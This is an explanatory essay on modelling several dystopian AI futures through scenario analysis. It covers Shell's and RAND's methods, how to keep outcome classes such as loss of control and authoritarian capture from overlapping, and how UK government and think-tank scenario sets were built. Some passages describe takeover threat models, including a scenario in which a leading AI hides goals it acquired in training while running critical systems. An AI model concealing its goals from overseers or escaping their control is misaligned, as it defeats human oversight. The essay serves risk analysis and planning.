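# Modelling several different pathways to dystopian AI futures in scenario analysis

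## What scenario analysis is and why the number of bad futures matters

Scenario analysis is a method of preparing for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Analysts write several accounts of how events might unfold, called *scenarios*, and decision-makers work out what they would do in each. Military planners used the method first, then oil companies and climate researchers, and researchers now use it for advanced artificial intelligence. Many of the AI futures they describe are bad. A small group might use AI to rule unchecked, surveillance might become so thorough that organised dissent is no longer practical, or people might lose control of AI systems. Some studies cover one of these outcomes and others cover several, which affects what advice a government or company can take from them.

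### From nuclear war to oil prices

Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, began scenario analysis in the 1950s. They laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and, as Millett recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2009), convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes, some of them desirable. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined a scenario, in terms later writers still cite, as a hypothetical sequence of events that directs attention to causes and to the points where somebody has to decide. Under that definition, an analyst who describes the year 2050 must also explain how the world got there and who could have chosen otherwise. A caution in *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, the think tank where Kahn later worked, bears directly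 on AI: a scenario dramatises the possibilities it covers but may do nothing to draw attention to those it leaves out.

Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in business. In 1965 it introduced a computer system that planned its cash flow six years ahead. Executives shut the system down in the early 1970s, according to Wilkinson and Kupers in *Living in the Futures* (2013), partly because it got a lot wrong even within those six years. Two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, had joined an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute in 1967. In September 1972 Shell's planners showed the company's top managers two families of futures, which Wack describes in *Scenarios* (1985). In the A family, an oil supply disruption arrived around 1975 and prices rose steeply. Its three scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody dealt with the shortage.

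The B family of scenarios, written before the oil embargo of autumn 1973, assumed that enough oil would keep flowing. The planners hardly believed in these scenarios, but wrote them to show managers how much their business-as-usual expectations took for granted. One version required three miracles: huge finds in every oil province, producer countries happy to drain their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity.

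How much credit the scenarios deserve is disputed. Wack admits that at most a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, treats the later success story as partly myth and argues that Shell also used the scenarios to persuade governments and the public that big oil companies had a rightful place in the future. Readers of any set of scenarios can therefore fairly ask whose interests the choice of futures serves.

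### The tests of a good scenario

Definitions of "scenario" agree a fair amount, although writers on the subject often complain that they don't. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) collected 405 statements of the form "a scenario is", kept the 77 that were actual definitions, and counted the most frequent terms in them. Of the 378 uses of these terms, 45 per cent concerned the future and forces outside the planner's control, and 34 per cent concerned the qualities of a good scenario, such as plausibility and narrative form. The remaining 21 per cent concerned the idea that scenarios come in sets whose members differ in some meaningful way.

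*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios with software, lists five tests for a scenario, including these four. It should be *plausible*, meaning that it could happen, which is a much weaker requirement than being likely. It should be internally *consistent*. In the paper's oil example, an embargo cannot stay in force after the cartel that enforces it has split. It should also be *relevant* to the decision and *challenging* to what its readers expect. These last two requirements are in tension. Wack compared the task to feeding a goldfish, where the bread has to be in front of the fish but within its reach.

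The fifth test, which applies to the whole set, is that the scenarios should be *differentiated*. They must differ in structure, not just vary one base case. Wack complained that most corporate scenarios failed this test because they only put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. An AI study with a fast and a slow version of the same machine takeover has much the same weakness, unless the difference in speed changes who can intervene.

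### Forecasts, scenarios, probability models and simulations

People often confuse scenarios with three other tools, and Shell used or met all of them.

A forecast is a prediction of what will happen. Wack reproduces a major oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand; by 1984, actual demand was far outside the forecast range. He argues that forecasts are often right, because the world often does not change much, but that they fail at turning points, when planners need them most. A scenario describes what could happen and how, so that planners can work out what they would do in that case.

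A probability model estimates how likely each outcome is if its assumptions hold. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30 per cent chance that any one oil province would yield the reserves that the three-miracles story required. If there were three provinces and the finds were independent, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. A simulation shows what happens if the world follows a given set of rules. Shell built simulation models to work out quickly what each alternative would mean for the business. In an AI study, the rules might cover how fast firms replace workers and how voters react. If 300 of 1,000 runs end in dictatorship, we can treat that as a 30 per cent probability in the real world only if we trust both the rules and the starting values.

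### Deep uncertainty

It is hard to prepare for only the most probable bad AI future, because people disagree about the model that would be used to rank the possibilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives the standard name for this condition, *deep uncertainty*. The term applies when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the main forces in a system relate to each other, what probabilities to put on the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. AI seems to involve all three.

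*Why They Disagree* (2025) documents disagreement about how the system works by breaking the opinions of public commentators into causal chains. Eight speakers held that the danger comes from people misusing AI, and that AI systems have no independent will. Seven described a few organisations or states gaining powerful AI, using it to monitor and subdue whole populations, and perhaps never giving up that power. Four saw the real risk as existing social and economic harms getting worse, including job losses and inequality. These people would draw different diagrams of the system, so better data on one variable would not settle their disagreement.

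They also value outcomes differently. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) contrasts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears human extinction and wants strict limits on AI development, with a camp whose worst fear is stagnation and regulatory overreach. The limits the first group wants are close to the future the second fears. A third group, the research institute DAIR, starts from present-day oppression and thinks society may reshape AI or reject it.

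A model with several dangers is less useful to a reader who is already sure that one is far greater than the others, but that confidence needs an argument. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveys methods ranging from novels to expert surveys and role-play, and concludes that none of them reliably predicts where AI is going. They can, however, widen the range of futures that people consider and give them a common language for debating those futures.

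### What counts as a dystopian AI future

A *dystopian AI future* is one in which people survive but live in lasting bad conditions that AI helped create or maintain. A bad decade is too short to count. In Avin's example, a ruthless few hold power through robot armies and individually tailored propaganda, with no hope of revolution.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can. *Superintelligence* is AI that far outperforms the best people at nearly all of it.

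Strictly speaking, extinction is not a dystopia, since nobody is left to live in one. Avin treats it separately, as something "worse still", in which a superintelligent system with the wrong goals gradually or rapidly makes the planet uninhabitable. Modellers still have good reason to include extinction in the same model as dystopias, because the same technical advances contribute to both. Anyone who counted only tyrannies would also see a policy as a success if it prevented tyranny by making extinction more likely. Loss of control, where AI systems pursue goals that people did not choose and people cannot stop them, belongs in the model too, because it might leave humanity extinct, or alive but powerless.

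*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), a collection of crisis scenarios, puts loss of control and power concentration in separate classes, alongside classes for biological and cyber threats. It varies each class along its own axes. One axis for loss of control is whether AI has begun to improve itself. The axes for power concentration include whether anyone intends the outcome and whether the actor has legitimate authority to use the capability.

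### A study with one bad ending

In a hypothetical study, researchers model loss of control as the only bad ending and ask whether a government should merge the leading AI companies into a single, closely guarded project. Merging them would end the race between the companies and leave more time for safety work, so the risk falls and the researchers recommend the merger.

Now add a second ending, *authoritarian capture*: lasting control of a state or of the world by a small group that escapes accountability. Whoever runs the only project is well placed to become that group. With invented figures, and on the assumption that at most one of the two endings occurs:

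| | Loss of control | Authoritarian capture | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| One merged project | 6% | 12% | 18% |

Anyone who sees only the first column will favour the merger, because it lowers the risk of loss of control by four points. But it also raises the risk of capture by seven points, so the total chance of a bad ending goes up. The merger is still worthwhile for anyone who thinks loss of control is more than 1.75 times as bad as capture. People can disagree about that ratio, but readers of the original study would not have known that the decision depended on it.

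*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the worry behind the example as a dilemma: an AGI with the wrong goals may take over, while an AGI that obeys its operators gives them an unprecedented concentration of power. The research group Forethought considers the merger itself in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* Its best guess is that centralisation would probably do net harm by concentrating power, though it calls this very uncertain.

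*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated access to AI is not in itself a catastrophe, and that wide access is not necessarily safe. An analyst who writes 12 per cent in the second column therefore needs to explain how the power would become harmful and why courts, elections or rivals would fail to correct it. Reducing one risk also need not increase the other. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that a government can gain control at the people's expense, but that several parties can also lose control together. It cites a figure of 88 per cent for three companies' combined share of business use of language models through programming interfaces, so one failure could hit many firms at once. Reducing that dependence might lower the figures in both columns, but an analyst would have to estimate both to find out.

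### Three kinds of path diversity

A *pathway* is the sequence of causes and events that leads from the present to an outcome. Pathways can differ in their causes, their outcomes, or the responses they require, so adding outcomes is only one way to make a model more varied.

The same bad future can have several causes. *Extreme power concentration*, a research map on the forum LessWrong, observes that most stories of this outcome follow one specific pathway, such as an AI-assisted coup. It gives a broader account in which, once AI can do the work, rulers no longer depend on workers, on soldiers who might refuse an order or on officials who might stall. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts causes into human misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals, and systemic effects that emerge as AI spreads through institutions. Causes also differ in speed. Some researchers expect a sudden break and others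 an accumulation of smaller harms, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts as rather unlikely. That may be a reason to give the slow pathways a low weight, but leaving them out of the analysis hides that judgement from the reader.

The merger example at first lacked diversity in outcomes. A model can have diverse causes without diverse outcomes, for example if it has ten routes that all end in a machine takeover.

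Diversity in responses is the easiest to overlook. In 1971 Wack's team wrote four scenarios: one without surprises, one in which producer governments tripled their tax take, one with half the economic growth, and one with more coal and nuclear power. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was consistent, but Shell's managers could not use them to decide what to do. AI scenarios can be checked for the same problem by asking whether anyone would act differently in response to each one. A coup by AI-run security forces and a slow loss of workers' bargaining power may both end in authoritarian capture, but rules about who commands military AI would do little to prevent the second. Some responses could reduce one risk while increasing another. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), surveillance could expose people who are plotting a coup but also strengthen authoritarian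 governments.

Considering a wider variety of futures takes more attention. Shell's early sets had six or seven scenarios. By the mid-1970s three were common, but managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 the norm was two. Software can handle far more. With six countries there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars between pairs, and the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues built found the eight that events could reach in five steps. Nobody can discuss thousands of futures in a meeting, but two are too few to cover capture, surveillance, stagnation and loss of control. A workable compromise is to build a large model and show decision-makers a small, deliberately varied selection from it.

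Analysts first define the bad outcomes so that they don't overlap, because overlap would make every later count unreliable. They then choose the *drivers*, the uncertain factors whose values separate one future from another, and keep the combinations of values that are consistent. Next they write the pathways, including both those that depend on a sudden event and those that build up slowly, and search for any they have missed. They need these pathways before they can assign probabilities or run simulations. After that, they can test a policy against all the bad futures, including those its designers never considered, and check whether the finished model is trustworthy.

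## Defining the bad outcomes and keeping them apart

An analyst can't simply combine several writers' lists of ways the future could go badly, because some writers sort futures by how much humanity loses and others by what causes the loss. The same dictatorship can so be two separate outcomes in one list and only part of an outcome in another.

### What the existing lists sort by

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically cut its potential. It divides such disasters into four classes. In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a *crunch*, people survive but never develop a posthuman civilisation, one with abilities far beyond those of present humans. In a *shriek*, they develop one, but it contains only a very small part of what would have been desirable. In a *whimper*,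 a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value.

These classes are based on lost potential, so similar governments can fall into different classes. A world government that halts technology and uses advanced surveillance to prevent revolts is a crunch. A repressive world government set up by the few people who control the first superintelligence is a shriek, because technology continues to develop. Anyone deciding who should be allowed to control powerful AI would probably care more about what these governments have in common than about this difference.

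Bostrom also sets a high bar, counting a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical reading of his essay, objects that this leaves out planetary-scale mass suffering whenever humanity survives it. The objection applies to any definition of dystopia that requires it to last, but it is somewhat weaker if the model can still include a ten-year tyranny as a stage on a pathway.

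*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) builds a later version of the classes around technological maturity, roughly the most productive and capable that a civilisation could feasibly become. Humanity may go extinct before reaching it, survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a hopelessly flawed way, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. Each class assumes that the previous ones have not happened, so a future fits only one of them. Extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, but the other two classes depend on a value judgement, so two analysts could agree on every fact about a future and still classify it differently.

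In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) distinguishes between worlds permanently stuck with no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form. According to the entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, he then divides the terrible civilisations by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an *enforced* dystopia, such as the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. In a *desired* dystopia, most people want the system, although it lacks nearly everything of value. In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody wants it. The entry's example of this last type is a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but none of them can safely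 stop first. Because this society has no tyrant, a list made up only of tyrannies would miss it.

In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, the futurist Jim Dator (2009) sorted images of the future from corporate plans, laws, science fiction and opinion polls into four archetypes: continued growth, collapse, discipline (a society organised around some set of fundamental values) and transformation by technology. Researchers still apply these archetypes to AI. Ackerman (2025), in *The Workflow as Medium*, links AI paternalism to discipline, and the failure of opaque AI systems to a collapse of trust. However, the archetypes are too coarse to serve as a list of bad outcomes, and Dator insists that none of them is good or bad in itself. In a class exercise, he used two versions of continued growth. In one, the United States severely restricts individual rights and lets only a few loyal citizens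 own companies. In the other, global corporations are the real rulers and a worldwide underclass has little or no work. Preventing one would do little to prevent the other.

Two lists from 2026 deal with AI specifically. Boaz Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes five families of scenario: catastrophic misuse, misaligned AI and loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller failures add up. The list mixes causes with outcomes. For example, a terrorist attack using AI, which is a form of misuse, could well lead to emergency rule by a few people, which is a concentration of power.

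*Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) uses a tree of questions instead. The first is whether anyone builds superintelligence. If someone does, the next is whether it shares human values, follows its operator's intentions, or does neither. If it follows its operator, the outcome depends on how many such systems there are. One leads to a world state, a few lead to power concentration, and many lead to an end that Borretti labels "MAD World". If nobody builds superintelligence but weaker AI still takes over almost all jobs, the result is a permanent underclass whose members have no income except from capital or welfare.

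A future that follows these questions reaches only one outcome, as a probability model requires. But the tree includes power concentration only after superintelligence, so it has no place for a coup carried out with weaker AI. Two other outcomes, a catastrophe through misuse and an international ban on superintelligence, branch directly from the present, and no question separates them from the rest.

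### When to split an outcome and when to merge two

To decide whether two futures belong in separate classes, an analyst can ask who holds power in each, whether people can escape it, what they have lost, and what would have prevented it. A clear difference in power, permanence or loss is a reason to separate them. If they differ only in what would have prevented them, it is better to treat them as one outcome with two pathways. For example, a sudden coup and a slow loss of workers' bargaining power are two pathways to authoritarian capture.

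*60+ Possible Futures* is a brainstormed list that is open to new entries only if they don't substantially overlap with existing ones. It still has separate entries for a small group that aligns AGI to its own interests and rules the world, for an American government that does much the same after a race with China, and for a Chinese government that wins that race. If the American government stayed answerable to its own voters, its entry could reasonably stay separate, although the outcome might be much the same for people in other countries. Otherwise, the three entries can merge into one outcome, authoritarian capture, with three pathways leading to it.

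The permanent underclass is harder to classify because it is an economic condition that could belong to any of three political futures. Borretti treats it as a separate outcome, while Barak treats it as one form of concentrated power and doubts that it could last in a democracy, because voters in economic pain would force the government to respond. If he is right, an underclass that can still vote is temporary and doesn't belong among the lasting outcomes. If the owners of AI can override elections, the outcome is authoritarian capture. Between these two cases, elections continue but governments that no longer need workers gradually stop listening to them. That is closer to *gradual disempowerment*, a slow decline of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, with no takeover event.

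Stagnation differs from the other bad outcomes mainly in what people lose. One entry in *60+ Possible Futures* describes an AGI that optimises the universe for the values people held in 2027. People later realise those values were poor, but nobody can stop the AGI. People chose its goals, no clique is in charge, and the scenario doesn't require poverty or surveillance. But people have lost the chance to correct a moral mistake, so this is a lasting halt in moral development.

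These questions don't determine how bad an outcome is. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is guardedly optimistic about rule by one or a few people with obedient superintelligence, on the grounds that people tend to become better under good circumstances. Many readers will find that hard to believe. But an optimist and a pessimist can use the same model if it defines authoritarian capture without specifying how bad it is, and each of them judges that separately.

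### Surveillance and authoritarian capture

Surveillance and authoritarian capture are distinct, though they often occur together and people often treat them as one outcome. Surveillance is a means, whereas authoritarian capture, or rule by a few, is an outcome, and either can occur without the other.

Rulers need mass monitoring mainly when they depend on people who might turn against them, and AI could end that dependence. Barak worries about a government staffed by AI systems that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if told to go after the government's political opponents. Its leader might be able to ignore public opinion without having to record everyone's conversations.

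Surveillance without capture can begin as a safety measure. In *60+ Possible Futures*, a world government decides that AGI is too dangerous, bans research on it, and records every keystroke, voice command and research meeting to enforce the ban. That government need not be a clique. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* describes Bostrom's later argument for more state capacity and global surveillance to stop anyone from inventing a devastating technology, an aim that voters could support. The ruler might not even be human. In Borretti's "The Singleton", a superintelligence built to follow an impersonal set of values puts everyone under constant surveillance and destroys the specialised chips that a rival system would need.

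As early as 2002, Bostrom described a crunch scenario in which surveillance protects a world government from insurrection, but he also recommended developing surveillance because it makes rules against dangerous technologies easier to enforce. An analyst who treats surveillance only as part of tyranny will therefore tend to miss futures in which it results from a policy against some other danger.

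A *surveillance state* is a separate outcome in which monitoring is so thorough that organised dissent is impractical, whoever governs. Its citizens might still be able to vote the government out, but they could not organise a protest or an opposition party without the authorities knowing every step. Under capture, people lose the power to remove their rulers, whether or not anybody watches them. The two outcomes also call for different safeguards, since limits on collecting and combining personal data would help against a surveillance state but would do little to stop a general with an army of robots that obey him.

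### Why classes with probabilities must not overlap

Bostrom describes a direct way to estimate humanity's chances of avoiding disaster, which is to give each possible disaster a probability, add up the probabilities and subtract the total from one. This works only if no possible future counts as more than one disaster.

Suppose an analyst gives a surveillance state a 20 per cent chance and authoritarian capture a 15 per cent chance. (All the figures here are invented.) Simple addition gives 35 per cent, and so a 65 per cent chance of avoiding both. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a future with both features, in which a small group rules through total monitoring. The sum has counted that future twice. The correct calculation is:

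P(surveillance or capture) = P(surveillance) + P(capture) − P(both) = 20% + 15% − 10% = 25%

The chance of avoiding both is therefore 75 per cent. Analysts can prevent the error by making a class for every combination of features, but five features that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations. A tie-break rule is simpler. If every future with both features counts as capture, capture stays at 15 per cent, the surveillance state drops to 10 per cent, and the total is again 25 per cent. The analyst should still report the overlap, or readers will think that mass monitoring is half as likely as it is in the model.

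One bad outcome can also lead to another. An elected government might build a monitoring system that voters can no longer dismantle, and ten years later a faction might use it to seize power. The analyst can classify futures by their first lasting outcome, which would make this one a surveillance state, or by their condition at a fixed date, as long as the same rule applies to every future.

Writers of narrative scenarios have good reasons to let their categories overlap. Dator accepts that some images of the future fit two of his four archetypes. He wants people to spend time in an unfamiliar future and work out how they would live in it, and he treats all four archetypes as equally likely in the long run, so no calculation depends on the borders between them. Barak says his families are not mutually exclusive. He is concerned with measures that reduce one danger but increase another. He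 also thinks a mixture is the most likely way for things to go badly, and strict borders would make mixtures harder to describe.

Even a careful list will be incomplete, so it needs a *residual class* for futures that fit none of the named outcomes. Bostrom puts a "something unforeseen" entry in each of his four classes, because it would be foolish to assume that we have thought of every significant risk. Without a residual class, an analyst has to divide the whole probability of a bad future among the listed outcomes, which makes each look more likely than it should.

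Barak describes the hot mess as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above". The "all" part overlaps with his other families, so the hot mess is not quite a residual class. He guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will be in this way, which would leave his four more specific families covering the less likely part of the danger. A modeller who agreed would need to divide the hot mess into narrower classes. Barak's example suggests how: job losses and a backlash against AI, then a terrorist attack, then secret American and Chinese projects, and finally a temptation for one side to strike first. A war between great powers is specific enough to have its own class.

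### What a combined survey question hides

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that included a question covering several outcomes. About 120 AI researchers and 400 registered US voters rated 18 risks on their likelihood of happening within a decade or two, from 0 to 100 per cent, and on their impact, from negligible to catastrophic.

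The sixteenth risk was titled "Dystopia". Respondents judged how likely it was that radically advanced AI would overtake existing governments and impose a form of government that most of humanity found unacceptable. Examples included constant surveillance, extreme poverty and a ban on religion or other critical liberties. The item therefore combined one cause, an AI takeover, with several harms that human rulers could also bring about.

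A voter who sees a 20 per cent chance of lasting surveillance under a human government and a 5 per cent chance of an AI takeover would be correct to answer 5 per cent to the dystopia question. Other survey questions covered weaker privacy protections, extreme income inequality, the power of AI companies and a global shift that favours authoritarian countries. None covered a lasting surveillance state or a seizure of power at home, so the voter's 20 per cent estimate would not be recorded.

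The results are hard to interpret for the same reason. People who gave a high impact rating to what the paper calls "AI government takeover", apparently the dystopia item, tended to give one to the collapse of civilisation too. The correlation was 0.81 among experts and 0.74 among voters, where 1 would be a perfect match. Respondents may have been reacting to the takeover and hardly thinking about surveillance or poverty, or they may see all of these as equally terrible. Voters also rated the existential risks, a group that included dystopia, as more likely than experts did. A government responding to the public's fear of dystopia could not tell from the answers whether to fund AI safety research or data protection.

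### Five outcomes

Gradual disempowerment and loss of control are the hardest outcomes to tell apart. Bostrom called a forerunner of gradual disempowerment a "whimper". In a world of fast-reproducing digital minds, those that spend some of their resources on unproductive "hobbies", which may include much of what we value, lose out to those that don't. A society could protect the hobbyists by taxing the rest, but it would then fall behind societies without such a tax. This requires no rebellion, and AI systems could likewise push people out of the economy and government while each system does exactly what its owner asked. Loss of control, by contrast, requires systems that pursue goals people did not choose. Tests that detect such goals would help to prevent loss of control, but they would not detect a problem in the obedient systems that cause gradual disempowerment.

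A future that fits several rows of the table counts under the highest one. The survey's AI-run dystopia would therefore count as loss of control, and a dictatorship that blocks new technology would count as authoritarian capture rather than stagnation. Bad futures that fit no row go in a residual class, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that destroys civilisation.

| Outcome | Who holds power | Why it is hard to leave | What people lose | What might have prevented it |
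|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems with goals that people did not choose | People cannot stop the systems | Their say over the future, and possibly their lives | Reliable alignment methods; limits on what untested systems may do |
| Authoritarian capture | A small group that escapes accountability | The group no longer needs anyone's consent | The power to remove their rulers | Divided command over powerful AI; courts and legislatures able to check its use |
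| Gradual disempowerment | No person or AI system in particular | Institutions work without people, and whoever slows down falls behind | Influence over the economy, culture and government | Agreements between countries to keep people in important roles |
| Surveillance state | Anyone, including an elected government | Opponents cannot organise unseen | Privacy and organised dissent | Legal limits on collecting and combining data |
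| Stagnation | Anyone, or nobody in particular | The means or the will to change has gone | Further economic, scientific or moral progress | Time limits on bans; room for dissent and experiment |

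## Choosing drivers and building consistent combinations

To work out which present uncertainties could lead to each bad outcome, an analyst needs drivers, such as the pace of AI progress or the number of leading AI companies, and a way to combine them. In *morphological analysis*, the analyst lists the values each driver can take, writes out every combination, and removes those whose values contradict each other. The remaining combinations are possible worlds, and the analyst writes stories about a few of them.

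Each yes/no driver doubles the number of combinations, so nine drivers give 512. Analysts don't need to read all of them, because most contradictions involve only two or three drivers. Nine drivers form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible pairings of values, so there are 144 pairings to check for contradictions. Each contradictory pairing rules out a quarter of the 512 combinations.

The Government Office for Science, which advises the UK government, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, have both used this method for AI and explained how they did it. The Government Office for Science's latest set of scenarios is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

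### What makes a useful driver

The Government Office for Science looks for *critical uncertainties*, factors that matter a great deal for the future of AI and are hard to predict. Its first set, drawn up in 2023, consisted of capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters by its own count (its published lists contain 22) and kept nine. It first asked whether a change in each parameter would alter a major decision, such as where to invest billions, and then considered where the parameter sat in the chain of causes. It dropped public backlash against AI as too far "upstream", because backlash matters mainly by making other things more likely, such as an international safety agreement, which was already on the list. It dropped job losses as too far "downstream", because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.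 Without this filter, many combinations of parameters would describe much the same world.

Yes/no parameters also need thresholds. The Centre defines "automated AI R&D" as AI agents being able to speed up the whole research process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them that way. "Powerful open-weight models" means that anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. A safety agreement counts only if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. These thresholds let readers classify a story the same way, but they produce some crude results, such as counting a binding agreement between 19 countries as no agreement.

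The right drivers also depend on who will use the scenarios. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government scenarios, it stopped treating AI capability as uncertain and assumed it would be high. The department wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, so scenarios without advanced AI were of little use.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

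In 2023 the Government Office for Science gave each of its five axes two plausible but extreme ends, which produced 32 combinations. Its team tested each end against every other and removed 19 incoherent combinations. Experts then voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they found most diverse and informative. The office gives no likelihoods, and the eight coherent combinations that weren't chosen are no less possible because of the vote.

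The June 2026 edition keeps the method but separates job losses from adoption, making six axes. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis, with 1 and 5 as the plausible extremes for 2030. Even a 1 on capability means AI much more capable than in 2026. A 1 on distribution means that a few companies and countries monopolise the best systems.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
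|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, the AI market falls, and defences contain most of the harm. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but freely downloadable models nearly match the best private ones, and states and criminals use them for frequent cyberattacks. In Augmented Growth, the most hopeful of the five scenarios, dangerous incidents have led allied countries to adopt shared safety standards, and most people keep their jobs. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, and only half of the workers replaced by AI find new jobs. In Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and leading companies controls access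 to the most advanced systems. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training and now runs critical systems.

The office also describes how its axes affect each other. Higher capability tends to reduce distribution, security and cooperation, and Take-Off follows that pattern. The office also expects people to trust insecure systems less and give them less autonomy, which should limit both adoption and job losses. Yet Take-Off combines the lowest security score with a 4 for adoption and a 5 for labour displacement.

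In the story, people adopt an unsafe system because they wrongly believe it is safe enough. The AI hides its goals well, and governments in an arms race dismiss the warnings. A more exact set of drivers might separate how secure AI is from how secure people think it is. Loss of control seems most likely where the two differ, and a single security axis can't show that difference.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

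The nine parameters of the Centre for Future Generations are economically useful AI agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, scalable alignment, a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner, powerful open-weight models, an escalating rivalry between the US and China, and a multilateral safety agreement. *Scalable alignment* is a method that keeps AI systems pursuing their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. Each parameter is either true or false, which gives the 512 combinations.

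The Centre published four rules for discarding combinations, and they are of different kinds.

The Centre removed the combination of a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, except where a multilateral agreement exists. This exclusion follows almost from the definitions. A clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of every competitor, so if it is American, the American lead over China can't be narrow. This reasoning doesn't cover a Chinese developer that is a year ahead of everyone else, and the yes/no coding has no obvious place for that future. Barak, by contrast, counts a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries among his five families of disaster.

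A second rule, that an arms race is unrealistic without automated AI research, is a judgement about plausibility. The Centre argues that governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that such research brings. The British office evidently disagrees to some extent. In its Open Frontier scenario, AI progress has slowed, yet the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres of influence, and conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips.

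Another rule removes futures that have neither automated research nor scalable alignment, on the grounds that alignment is less urgent when AI is weaker. Taken literally, the rule would keep futures without automated research only if they had scalable alignment. Presumably the team just stopped varying alignment where it made little difference.

The remaining rule concerns relevance. The Centre left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, and states that this was "not because it is unlikely". It considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. (The code printed beside the rule sets guardrails to zero, which would remove the futures with misuse instead; the wording makes the intention clear.)

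A relevance rule can do more damage than a mistaken plausibility rule, because readers tend to assume that missing futures are unlikely. In the published set, open models do little harm in only one ending, A Bright Winter, where companies release only older or smaller ones. Every future with powerful open models includes serious misuse. A government that used the set to test a ban on such models would never consider a future in which the ban is expensive and prevents very little harm.

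The four rules reduce the number of possible combinations from 512 to 210. They allow five of the eight joint combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry, seven of the eight for front-runner, American lead and agreement, and three of the four for open weights and guardrails. No rule restricts useful agents, so both values remain. Multiplying these gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations.

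The team used judgement to cut these to about ten. It grouped combinations that led to similar stories, and kept a variation separate only if it changed what a decision-maker would need to do. For example, it built one group around automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. If open-weight models made no real difference to that story, they didn't get a separate scenario. The team also thought readers could absorb roughly ten scenarios.

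Twenty experts, chosen to exclude people with direct industry ties, then commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Some experts thought a long, wary standoff was also possible, so the published arms race scenario has two endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives each of its five scenarios one beginning and two possible endings.

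### Which bad futures the two sets contain

The table sorts the scenarios into the five outcomes defined earlier, based on the main condition at the end of each story. Neither team sorted its scenarios this way.

| Kind of future | Government Office for Science | Özcan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Take-Off | Loss of Control |
| Authoritarian capture | None | Silicon Blackmail, a borderline case |
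| Gradual disempowerment | Transformation Economy, in its early stages | The Agent Economy, in its early stages; The Cognitive Revolution |
| Surveillance state | None | None |
| Stagnation | None | None |
| Other bad futures: misuse, war or the threat of war | Open Frontier | Decentralised Mayhem; Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Mostly good, mild or unresolved | Slow Burn; Augmented Growth | A Bright Winter; Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |

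Slow Burn and A Bright Winter don't count as stagnation, because only AI progress slows. Medicine, the economy and moral debate can all continue.

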